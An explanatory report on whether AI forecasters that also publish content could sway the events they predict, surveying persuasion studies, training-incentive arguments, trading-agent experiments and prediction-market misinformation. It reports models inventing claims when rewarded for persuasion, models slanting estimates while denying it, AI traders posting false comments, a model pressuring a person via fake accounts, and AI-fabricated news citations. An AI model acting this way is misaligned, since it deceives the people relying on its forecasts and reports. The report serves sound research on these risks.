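Several experiments have measured how optimising a model to persuade affects its factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The method was similar to that of the group's later experiments against expert persuaders. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

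An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. Accuracy fell when the researchers told models to persuade with facts and evidence, which was the most effective of the eight strategies they tried. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The table shows the effects of four other changes, in percentage points.

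| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to invent information | No clear change | −2.5 |

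With the combination of settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect rose to 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The last two rows of the table suggest that false claims don't make models more persuasive. Inventing information didn't help, and models can learn from successful conversations while becoming more accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may become less accurate because they eventually run out of reliable claims when they have to produce many. If so, an operator could make a model less accurate by rewarding persuasion, even without ever rewarding a lie.

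In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In nine of ten comparisons, harmful content such as misleading sales claims, disinformation or populist rhetoric became more common.

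Disinformation increased most in Qwen's social media posts. One form of training raised Qwen's share of wins against the untrained model from 50% to 57.5%, and the share of its posts with disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's social media posts were the exception. They also won more often after the same training, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the election task, the same training raised Llama's share of wins to 54.9% and its disinformation rate from 5.1% to 6.4%.

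These changes are small in absolute terms, and some are harder to interpret because the paper's abstract pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another. The audience was also artificial, except in one test on sales pitches, where people preferred the trained Llama's version in 56% of 925 choices.

Rewarding a shift in belief had a much larger effect in a courtroom game. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how much they raised a simulated juror's probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the smallest model raised that probability to an average of 59% before training and 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

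In this game, false claims and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with success. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage with human listeners. The difference may be because the juror was another language model. This matters for forecasting because AI forecasters also read articles written by other models.

The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own inventions. Wei and colleagues showed models from different stages of training the same invented claims and asked whether each was true. Models from later stages accepted more of them, and all the models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. A model that can still recognise that its argument is false could give an accurate forecast if asked, but it may lose that ability once it accepts its own inventions.

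### What the studies did not measure

These experiments measured factual claims and listeners' opinions. No published study seems to have trained a model to persuade and then scored the model's probability forecasts against real outcomes. Some of the closest work concerns bias without a reward for persuasion. *OptimismBench* (2026), for example, tests whether models' judgments are biased towards good or bad outcomes. The bias changed by less than two points when the scenario was about the user or a friend instead of a stranger, so flattery is an unlikely cause.

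Betley and colleagues tested a situation closer to one where a forecast is also a message. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. An unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude models often revised an estimate until it favored the good cause, while stating that the money had not influenced it.

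The user had made it fairly clear which answer they wanted, so some of this effect may be sycophancy rather than a moral preference. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. Either explanation would worry a finance office, because the estimate changed depending on its consequences. But nobody knows how many giraffe spots there are, so a model can change its estimate a lot without contradicting any evidence. Polls and market prices help anchor a forecast of a vote, which may leave less room for bias.

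## Would a trained AI model actually act on these incentives?

A model trained on a score that rewards influence won't necessarily seek influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found that honest forecasts rarely score best when forecasts affect outcomes, but this result is about the score rather than the behavior of trained models. Whether a model seeks influence depends on whether influencing an outcome ever improved its results during training, and on how it generalizes to situations that its training didn't cover.

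### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine whose makers want only accurate predictions. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* identifies four ways it goes wrong. First, some of its predictions come true because people act on them. Second, it has an incentive to prefer a predictable world, even a horrible one, since permanent oppression would make its forecasts reliable. Third, a prediction market can create the opposite incentive, since a trader who can cause a surprise can bet on it first. Fourth, part of the machine starts to think strategically. That part survives training because it supplies enough useful information to make up for the inaccuracies it introduces for its own purposes.

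Some readers doubted that a predictor would do any of this by default. A machine-learning model produces answers by finding patterns in its input data. If the data include facts about the model itself, it treats them as it would facts about the weather, because nothing marks them as facts about the machine that is answering. On this view, a predictor need not represent its own forecast as a cause of anything. A stock analyst might realise that a column calling a share overvalued would make its price fall, and so look for something to write that will still be true once investors have read it. A plain predictor has no particular reason to take that extra step.

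One reply was that training favours simple models. A predictor forecasting a world that contains itself would hold the same information twice, once in the mechanism that makes predictions and once in its representation of the world. A model that merged the two copies would be simpler, and it would recognise its forecasts as its own. Doubters answered that a compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code, and that a model could find its own behaviour easy to predict without identifying with it.

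Another exchange made more progress, because the two sides turned out to have different kinds of training in mind. If the developer trains a model on a fixed set of past questions and then stops, a model that takes account of its own influence has no advantage. Such a model can do better than one that ignores its influence if it forecasts future events and the developer trains it on the outcomes. The doubters accepted that this second procedure was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, and said they were not defending it.

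A predictor can also push events in one direction without having a model of itself. Suppose a system announces either A or B each day, and announces A as often as it estimates that A happens. When it announces A, A follows 99% of the time. When it announces B, B always follows. The system treats its announcements as having no effect and keeps adjusting its estimate to match what happens. If it starts by announcing A half the time, A happens on 49.5% of days, so it begins to announce A slightly less often. Eventually it announces B every day and is always right, so the learning process has selected the more reliable self-fulfilling prediction even though no part of the system was searching for one.

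### Why the training method matters

If a developer trains a forecaster on referendums from 2024, nothing the model writes can change the results, so it gains no advantage from trying to steer them. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such a model may learn how the world works, and learn to report what it believes, without learning to steer outcomes through its forecasts.

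With live questions, the learning method matters. In the earlier example of an electorate that follows forecasts closely, publishing a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 60%, but a forecast of 100% has the best expected score. A model that currently publishes 70% makes the true chance 65%.

Ordinary gradient training, the standard way to fit a neural network, adjusts the forecast towards each result in proportion to the error. If the measure passes, the forecast moves up in proportion to 0.3, and if it fails, the forecast moves down in proportion to 0.7. The average push is

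0.65 × 0.3 − 0.35 × 0.7 = −0.05,

so the forecast falls. It stops falling at 60%, where the two pushes cancel out. The procedure takes each result as given and never credits the forecast with having changed it.

Learning by trial and error can move the forecast the other way. If the developer tries different forecasts and reinforces those with the best average scores, 70% scores better than 60% (an expected Brier loss of 0.23 against 0.24), 80% scores better than 70%, and the forecast climbs to 100%. Treutlein and Hudson name policy gradients and Q-learning as two common methods that can have this result. Policy gradients make a model more likely to repeat answers that scored well. Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible answer so that the model can choose the one with the highest estimate.

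Gradient training on live questions is the safer of the two, but it leads towards a fixed point, which can be harmful, as in the bank run example. Treutlein and Hudson prefer this to a model that chooses the fixed point with the best score, but they think the safest predictor would forecast only what it can't influence. They also warn that on new questions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one training rewarded.

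### Four routes to influence

Developers might never intend to reward influence and still end up with a model that uses it. Hudson lists four ways this could happen.

A model that considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score will favour forecasts that help to bring about their own success. A developer could build in this kind of search, or a model could learn it as a general way to solve problems. A dual-role system could search over articles as well as probabilities.

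Selection among models can have the same effect. An operator might run many models and keep only the most accurate, or competition between companies might eliminate the less accurate ones. A model that habitually writes articles favouring the likelier side would then tend to survive, even though nobody had rewarded it for writing them.

Selection of this kind needs either a large effect or many questions. Suppose two models forecast equally well, but one model's articles raise the likelier side's chance from 60% to 64% in every vote it covers. That model's expected Brier loss is only 0.0096 lower. If the models cover separate votes, each would need about 1,200 before the expected gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from luck. If the articles raised the chance to 80%, each would need only about 40. An operator that picks the winner after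 a dozen referendums is therefore mostly rewarding luck, unless the articles have a very large effect.

A third possibility is that a model trained only on past questions generalises badly to live ones. Two models could have identical records on past referendums even if one had learned to report its actual estimate and the other to do whatever gets the best score. Both aims lead to the same forecasts when the outcome can't change, so the models would behave differently only once voters could read what they wrote. Training on past questions therefore doesn't teach a model to avoid influencing outcomes, even though it removes the reward for doing so.

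Finally, Hudson suggests that developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training. The argument that gradients take each result as given would not apply to those models, so they might act on these incentives.

Published methods for training language models to forecast generally use resolved questions. The model answers as if on an earlier date, and the developer scores the answer immediately against the known result. This is more convenient than waiting months for live questions to resolve, and it is safer because the model can't influence an outcome that has already happened. Developers often use reinforcement learning, because the forecast comes at the end of a written chain of reasoning and they want to reward the reasoning that led to good forecasts. This suggests that the protection comes from using resolved questions rather than from the learning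 method. If an operator applied the same procedure to open questions while its forecasts and articles were public, it could start rewarding the model for influencing outcomes, even with the same scoring code.

Developers may already select on live questions in a weaker sense, when they choose between versions of a model by their results on ForecastBench or in a Metaculus tournament. Few voters read benchmark entries, so this selection has little chance to favor versions that influence outcomes. That would change if the version being tested also wrote for a newspaper. Outsiders usually can't tell which questions a company used to train or choose its forecaster.

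### Drawing the incentive

Researchers can use a causal influence diagram to check whether a particular arrangement rewards influence. Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind developed the method for AI systems. The diagram shows a system's decisions, the events it cannot fully control and the score it receives as separate points, with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control an event, which Everitt's team calls an instrumental control incentive, only if the arrows lead from the system's decision to the event and then on to the score.

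When a forecaster reports privately to the finance office, its score depends on both its forecast and the referendum result. Assuming that the office's budget doesn't affect the vote, the forecast can't influence the result, so the forecaster has no incentive to control the result.

Publishing the forecast adds an arrow from the forecast to the result, because voters may react to it. Producing content adds a path that bypasses the forecast, running from the articles to the result and then to the score. Even if the finance office kept the forecast secret until after the vote, the articles could still make the result easier to predict. If a person has to judge whether the forecast came true, the articles may also affect the score by influencing that person's opinion.

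When a model is trained on past questions, its forecasts and articles can't affect the results. If a client pays the operator for a Yes vote, the operator's income depends on the result, so the operator has an incentive to control the vote even if nobody scores the forecast.

The test finds incentives that could exist given the arrows in the diagram, but it doesn't measure their size, which depends on how strongly voters respond and on the scoring rule. It also shows only what the score rewards, which a model may never have learned to pursue. Everitt's basic test covers a single decision, whereas a dual-role system makes at least two. The forecast and the article can count as a single decision if one model produces both and receives one score for the pair. If the developer rewards the writing only for clarity, the article can still affect the vote, and through it the forecast score, but the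 writing model gets no reward for that.

### Learners that changed their own inputs

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike ran early experiments on this problem in 2020. They studied what they called auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the data it later receives. For example, a system that recommends articles can change its readers' interests or drive some readers away, so it then has a different audience to predict.

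One test gave simple learning programs a choice between a larger reward now and a better position later. The researchers set the programs up to maximize only immediate reward, so a program working as intended would take the larger reward now. They then added an outer layer of training that compared whole programs over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. Some programs began to give up immediate reward for a better position later. Programs using Q-learning sometimes did this even without the outer layer. In a simulated recommendation service, programs with a strong outer layer also improved their results by changing their audience.

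The outer layer matters because it evaluates a program by its total score, including any gains from changing its own situation. Treutlein and Hudson apply the same reasoning to forecasters. If a developer automatically searches for the training settings with the lowest total loss, the search will favour settings that produce influential forecasts, even if each training step doesn't account for influence. Krueger and colleagues could prevent the behaviour in their tests by moving programs between environments, so that no program inherited the situation it had created. An operator can't easily do this with a referendum, because there is only one electorate.

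Models in Hudson's later toy experiments also learned to manipulate. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker, who relied on the forecasts to choose one. The training procedure took into account how each forecast would affect the choice. The network became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but after some early progress its forecasts across all eight actions grew worse. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. A wrong forecast could keep the decision-maker from choosing an action, and then nobody would discover the error.

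These experiments show that simple systems can learn to exploit their influence when training credits them for it. Hudson built that credit in deliberately, while in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues it came in through the outer layer. None of the systems was a language model that wrote for people. Influence might be harder for a large model to learn, because the effect of one article on a vote is small and noisy, or easier, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how persuasion works.

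### Trading agents that also wrote messages

The closest experiment to a dual-role system rewarded language models financially for accurate forecasts and let them send public messages. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) put three AI traders in a prediction market on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. In the simpler versions, each trader privately learned one relevant fact, such as whether sales in a certain country had exceeded a million. Together, the three always had enough information to answer the question. Each started with £1,000, and they took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds.

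The market used a pricing rule based on the logarithmic score, so a trader made money by moving the price towards the truth. On each turn, a trader also wrote a note that only its later self could read. In half of the set-ups, it could also post a public comment, which could be false. A trader that expected to trade again had a reason to withhold its information, since other traders could use it to move the price first.

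Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments averaged 40, and the private note was longer 94% of the time. Galanis calls this information hoarding. But the trader justified its decision in the private note, so that note might have been longer even if the trader had nothing to hide.

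The content of the comments is better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash classified each comment by whether it revealed the trader's private fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders were most guarded in the first round. Asking them to maximise their profit over the whole market, instead of the current round, had no detectable effect on their honesty. About half of the markets included a summary of earlier markets, which reported that public comments had made no difference to the accuracy of prices. The odds of a less truthful comment were about 2.4 times as high with this summary, although the prompt didn't tell traders to deceive anyone. The markets with the summary all ran later than those without it, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised, but the model versions were the same.

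The traders showed little sign of planning. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when they knew it would last nine rounds. The trader who acted in round 6 of a nine-round market would trade again in round 9, and so had a reason to withhold information. However, the same trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its position in the order could explain part of this pattern. Galanis also points out that the other two traders did not become much more open on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. This is weaker evidence, because they had no incentive to be honest either.

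In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models brought prices close to the truth more often in the three easier versions of the task. In the hardest version, which required traders to reason about what others knew about one another, prices ended close to the truth in only 16.7% of markets and near 50% in 66% of them. The analysis of messages covered only the January models, most of which were small, and stronger models have appeared since. The failure to plan is therefore weak evidence about what a current system would do.

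The comments did not make the final prices detectably more or less accurate, so the traders' secrecy seems to have done little harm. More importantly for the tram referendum, the company's profits were fixed before trading began, so a trader could mislead the others about them but couldn't change them. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models will slant what they publish when they profit from a forecast, but not about whether they would try to make the forecast come true.

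No published experiment seems to have given a language model a live event to forecast, a reward for accuracy and the means to influence the event. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model in one of its tests had used fake accounts to pressure a real person. This shows that current models can attempt this kind of influence, but that model had no forecast to protect. A direct test could use a harmless event, such as a vote among paid volunteers on which film to watch. Researchers could score the model on its forecast in randomly chosen trials, and compare how strongly it promoted the film more likely to win with and without scoring.

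### Shared weights and shared memory

No study seems to have compared a forecaster and a writer that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with a pair that doesn't. We can therefore only infer from the experiments above whether the danger is greater when the same model does both jobs.

Shared weights should matter mainly during training, because adjusting a model to improve its forecasts also alters the model that writes the articles. This needn't make the model more inclined to influence events. If it practises forecasting only on past questions and is rewarded for clear writing, neither kind of training rewards it for swaying a vote. The risk is greater if the developer gives one reward for a whole task that includes an article and a forecast on a live question, because the training then reinforces the article's wording along with the probability. Sharing weights could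 also pass on weaknesses. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to win trials became worse at recognising their own fabrications, and a forecaster with the same weights might too.

Shared memory should matter mostly after training. A writing model that can see a published forecast of 60% can identify which result would improve the forecast's score. Otherwise, it would have to guess. But a second copy of the same model, given the same polls, would probably produce a similar forecast, so hiding the forecast from a copy conceals less than hiding it from an unrelated model.

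If an operator repeatedly tries pairs of unrelated models and keeps the pair with the best accuracy on live questions, the operator can end up with a writer whose articles help the forecaster, even though the two models have never communicated.

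## What has happened where one company runs forecasts and publishes content about them?

Prediction market companies are the best-documented examples of companies that display probabilities and publish content about the same events. The two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, let customers trade contracts on elections, wars and sports, and both post news on social media. Traders, not company staff, set the probabilities, so a company that wanted a different number on its site would have to persuade traders or trade in its own market. Polymarket is closer than Kalshi to an AI system that both forecasts events and produces persuasive content, because it also publishes AI-written news about its markets.

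### Fees and bets

A company that earns fees on trading makes money whichever way the price moves, while one that bets on results needs the price or the result to go in its favour. Suppose an exchange takes one cent whenever a one-dollar contract on the tram measure changes hands. A false report that the mayor has abandoned the tram leads traders to sell 50,000 contracts, and they buy 50,000 back once the mayor denies it. The exchange earns $1,000, although the price ends up where it started. A false report in the tram's favour could have earned it just as much.

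An exchange therefore earns fees from content that makes people trade, whichever outcome the content favours. The Office of Representative Krishnamoorthi similarly argued in a letter to Polymarket that the company and its users could both profit from speculation driven by allegations of election fraud. But an exchange needs customers to trust its prices, which gives it some reason to avoid publishing falsehoods. If the exchange or an affiliate traded in its own markets, it would also have a stake in the outcome.

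### AI-written news beside real prices

Many of Polymarket's busiest markets have a "Market Context" timeline, in which AI-written entries describe news events and explain how each one moved the price. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University, downloaded every timeline on a market with at least $1 million at stake, a total of 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. According to CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), almost a third of the markets with entries had citations to Associated Press articles that don't exist. The researchers sent the agency 353 links, and a spokesperson confirmed that none led to an authentic AP story.

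The errors were concentrated in election markets. In the market on the 2028 US presidential election, one entry reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running, which she had never said. Six weeks later, another attributed a 40% fall in her price to a fundraising shortfall in the same nonexistent campaign. Other entries reported Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, losing his re-election in July 2025 and winning it in September, although the election was not until November 2026.

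At least one error seems to have come from propaganda. On 23 May, an entry cited the *Financial Times* as reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had reported only that they were getting closer to one. The entry linked instead to Pravda Trump, a site that belongs to a pro-Russian influence network and had misreported the story as a completed deal. The Tow Center found more than a thousand citations of that network across Polymarket. Researchers had warned that AI forecasters could use misleading web pages as evidence, and in this case such a page was apparently cited next to the odds.

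The Tow Center's study gives no overall error rate. The 353 false AP links amount to about one for every 184 entries, but they cover only one news agency and one kind of mistake, so the full rate must be higher. The risk is that a trader sees a real fall in price, reads an invented reason for it and concludes that the fall was justified. That would be influence on the people who bet, one of the four routes between forecasting and persuading. The study doesn't show that anyone traded because of an entry, that the entries affected prices or that anyone intended them to. The examples look more like carelessness than an attempt to help a candidate.

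According to a note on the timelines, they are experimental, are not trading advice, and play no role in deciding who wins a bet. Polymarket did not answer the Tow Center's detailed questions.

### Posts, badges and paid promoters

Both companies have also published false news under their own names. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* describes several posts from early 2026. Polymarket attributed a quotation to Jeff Bezos, who publicly denied saying it. During a communications blackout that made independent reporting almost impossible, it also claimed that Iran's government had lost control of Tehran. Kalshi suggested that the United States was in "technical talks" with Denmark about buying Greenland, then deleted the post after Denmark clarified that the talks were about Arctic security.

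The Greenland post is the most relevant because Kalshi was running a market on whether President Trump would buy the island, and a false report of talks could have made the purchase look more likely to traders. CNN displayed the market's odds, according to the media newsletter Status. Nobody has shown that the post moved the price or that Kalshi wanted it to.

Kalshi's spokesperson, Elisabeth Diana, told Axios that the company rarely relies on inaccurate sources, and that this happens when it is moving fast. She said that getting three posts wrong out of hundreds is different from making up news for fun and engagement. Polymarket did not respond.

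In CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026), the Tow Center identified at least eleven news-style accounts on the social network X that displayed a Polymarket badge or mentioned working with the company. Together they had more than three times as many impressions as Polymarket's official account. One of them, NewsWire, averaged over 200 million impressions a month, and its misleading claim that Trump was considering eliminating NASA drew more than 20 million.

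It is unclear how much Polymarket pays these accounts, or whether it pays all of them. The false claims were not necessarily tied to any bet, which fits an effort to attract attention better than an effort to move a particular price. Kalshi stopped using affiliate badges in February 2026. Its spokesperson said the company wanted to avoid any association with something that might move a market, so Kalshi was aware of the risk.

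A forecast can become persuasive material after it fails, as happened in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Before the vote, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket favoured Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star, to finish second and reach the November runoff, although the largest polls put him third. His odds fell as officials counted later ballots, and Nithya Raman, a progressive Democrat, overtook him. In posts labelled as paid partnerships with Kalshi or Polymarket, several influencers shared the changing odds and alleged that officials were stealing the election.

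Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) cites former employees who said the companies offered up to $500 a post. According to Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, an influencer whose market turns out to be wrong has an incentive to allege fraud and keep their audience and contract, rather than admit the mistake and risk losing both.

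Kalshi told Semafor that the posts broke its marketing rules and that it had asked the influencers to remove them. Polymarket withdrew its sponsorship from some creators but did not ask anyone to delete a post. In August, the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) published a letter urging the platforms to vet their paid influencers before the midterm elections. Kalshi later warned its partners in a memo that it would drop anyone who alleged without evidence that a result was rigged, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026).

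Nothing in the reporting suggests that either company asked for the fraud claims. The posts appeared after voting had ended, so they could affect whether people accepted the count but not the count itself. Odds published before a vote might affect turnout, and Maryland's elections chief, Jared DeMarinis, fears that lopsided odds will keep people at home. Research on election forecasts suggests that this is plausible but has not proven it.

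### The staged bets

The strongest evidence of deliberate deception concerns advertising. The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of 1,105 videos by ten creators. About 70% of the videos showed bets, which totalled roughly $1.9 million and were all fake. Polymarket had built copies of its own website for the filming, including one at "poiymarket.com".

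In 118 videos, creators celebrated nearly $900,000 in winnings on bets that would have lost more than $166,000. One student appeared to win $100,000 on a bet that Trump would say "McDonald's" in January, but the footage of Trump was two months old. More than 50 real accounts made that bet, and all of them lost.

The *Journal* reported that Polymarket paid the creators about $2,000 to $3,000 a month and told them not to disclose it. According to passages quoted in Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026), creators sent finished videos to Polymarket for review and said the company asked for a new version if a video was dull or obviously fake. If that is accurate, Polymarket can't put all the blame on its marketing contractor. *Polymarket allegedly faked trades. Chances are slim Trump admin investigates* (Grigera Naón, 2026) quotes Polymarket's reply that it was carrying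 out a "comprehensive audit" of its promotional content.

The videos don't fit any of the four routes, because their purpose was to recruit customers rather than to change a probability or an event. A company that earned fees would benefit from new customers whichever side they bet on. The case does show that Polymarket was willing to pay for false content when it was good for business.

### Do false prices last?

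Kalshi says that other buyers cancel out attempts to manipulate the odds. Two experiments that tested this had different results. In 2006, the economists Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a study of laboratory markets in which some traders had a financial incentive to distort the price. Prices remained as accurate as before, because the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade.

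Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi later ran a field experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. In each of 817 markets, they moved the price in a randomly chosen direction. The effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still detectable. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

The two results are compatible if people correct false prices faster when more of them are paying attention and they have more to gain. Traders would probably respond to a false price in a presidential market within minutes, but one in a market on a city's tram might last for weeks. Manifold also uses play money, which gives people less reason to correct a mistake, so false prices may last longer there than they would on Kalshi.

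Both experiments tested misleading trades without testing misleading news. If a believable article accompanies a jump in price, it may also mislead some of the traders who would otherwise correct the price. After the doubtful Kid Rock poll, the price had recovered just under half of its fall by the end of the day. One case can't establish a pattern, and even a correction within a day wouldn't help anyone who had already sold at the lowest price.

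### Odds in the news

Even a brief distortion in a prediction market's price can matter if a broadcaster reports it before traders correct it. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported Kalshi's first major news deal, which brought its data to CNN's television, digital and social channels. CNBC and Fox News also work with Kalshi. Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, and the newsletter platform Substack have partnerships with Polymarket.

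CNBC owns a small stake in its partner Kalshi, which it discloses in its stories about prediction markets, according to The New Republic's *The Media's Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil's Bargain*. Because a shareholder gains when Kalshi grows, regardless of which candidate wins, the stake gives CNBC a reason to make prediction markets look useful but little reason to want one set of odds over another. Status cites reporting by *Business Insider* that Kalshi's deals with CNN and CNBC involve payments, but CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that who pays whom, and for what, remains largely undisclosed.

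The companies argue that market data improves journalism. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, thinks it helps news organisations, which have traditionally explained past events, explain what may happen next. Diana describes it as a complement to polls because it shows what people expect, while polls record what they want. CNN told Status that it uses the odds alongside polls and other sources, and that the odds do not affect its editorial judgment.

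Critics point out that traders are not a representative sample of the public, which is a good reason not to present odds as public opinion but doesn't make the odds bad forecasts. Research from the London Business School and Yale, described in The New Republic, attributes the accuracy of prediction markets mainly to informed traders who make up fewer than 4% of accounts. If so few people keep prices accurate, a price could stay wrong for some time when a false report misleads them or when they ignore a market. In the Los Angeles primary, the largest polls ranked the candidates correctly while the markets did not, though a single primary is weak evidence about which is better in general.

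Status describes a hypothetical feedback loop. Someone spends millions on contracts that pay out if the US takes over Greenland, a network reports the higher odds as news, and the coverage makes a takeover seem more realistic to the public and perhaps to officials. Nobody appears to have documented a complete loop of this kind. Fox News has said it won't rely on Kalshi for its election coverage, which would prevent the loop where it could do the most harm.

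The *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation of the staged bets while its publisher had a deal with Polymarket, which is some evidence that a partnership need not stop a newsroom from reporting.

### Changing the record of an event

If a record determines the payout, traders can't profit from correcting it when it is false, the way they can with a false rumour. Bettors therefore have a reason to pressure whoever writes the record.

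On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile did not count as a strike. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had apparently bet on "No" tried to make him write that Israel had intercepted the missile.

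The first messages were polite requests for a correction. Then someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another bettor offered a journalist part of the winnings for persuading him. Finally, a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian, mentioning his parents and siblings, and claimed that the report would cost the bettors $900,000. Fabian went to the police and did not change the story.

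The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) confirms that *Washington Post* reporters reviewed one of the threatening messages, which supports Fabian's account. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The messages show that the senders wanted to change the record, but they failed.

In the second case, Polymarket used maps of the war in Ukraine to decide bets on which towns Russia had captured. The maps came from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. In November 2025, someone edited the institute's map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that a bet on the town's capture was settled using the edited map before the advance disappeared from it.

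The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit and that the institute removed it, but doesn't mention betting. 404 Media puts the edit shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while the institute dates it to the night of 15–16 November in US Eastern time, at least half a day later.

People had put $1.3 million into the market, and a winning long shot could return as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. A single unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. No published evidence shows that this person made a bet or took a payment, so the motive is unproven. The effect of the map edit is better established,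 since it changed the official answer and the bet reportedly paid out while Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town.

No AI system is known to have been involved in either case. But the outcome of each bet depended on very few people, in one case on whoever could edit a map. The early stage of the campaign against Fabian would have taken much less work with an AI system that could write hundreds of plausible correction requests, each with a different name and argument.

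Semafor cites an NPR report that federal authorities are investigating whether George Santos, a former congressman, posted a video saying he would attend the president's State of the Union address and then bet on Kalshi that he wouldn't. If he did, the video made the winning contract cheaper, and he could make sure it paid out by staying home.

### xAI

Polymarket and Kalshi rely on traders for their forecasts, but xAI has its own forecasting system. Two of its entries were among the systems that ForecastBench could not distinguish from superforecasters. xAI also developed the chatbot Grok and acquired the social network X, according to The Block's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI integrates with Kalshi, Paradigm-backed prediction market*. By July 2026, Grok was a product of Elon Musk's rocket company, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). In August the AI business,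 now called SpaceXAI, connected Grok and X more closely so that Grok agents could carry out multi-step tasks inside X, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026). One group therefore has a system that forecasts, a system that writes and a network on which to distribute the results.

xAI also has ties to both Polymarket and Kalshi. SBC News (2025) reported in June that Polymarket had become X's official prediction market partner, with plans for a product that combined X posts with commentary from Grok. According to InGame, Kalshi had announced its own deal with xAI the month before and retracted the announcement within hours. The two companies later agreed on a partnership. Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi To Integrate Elon Musk’s xAI Into Prediction Markets* describes a plan to build Grok into Kalshi's trading platform, where it would provide analysis to inform customers' trades.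 xAI has also demonstrated Grok using Polymarket's data on the 2025 World Series, as Jakobson reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 Demo Taps Polymarket for Prediction Data*.

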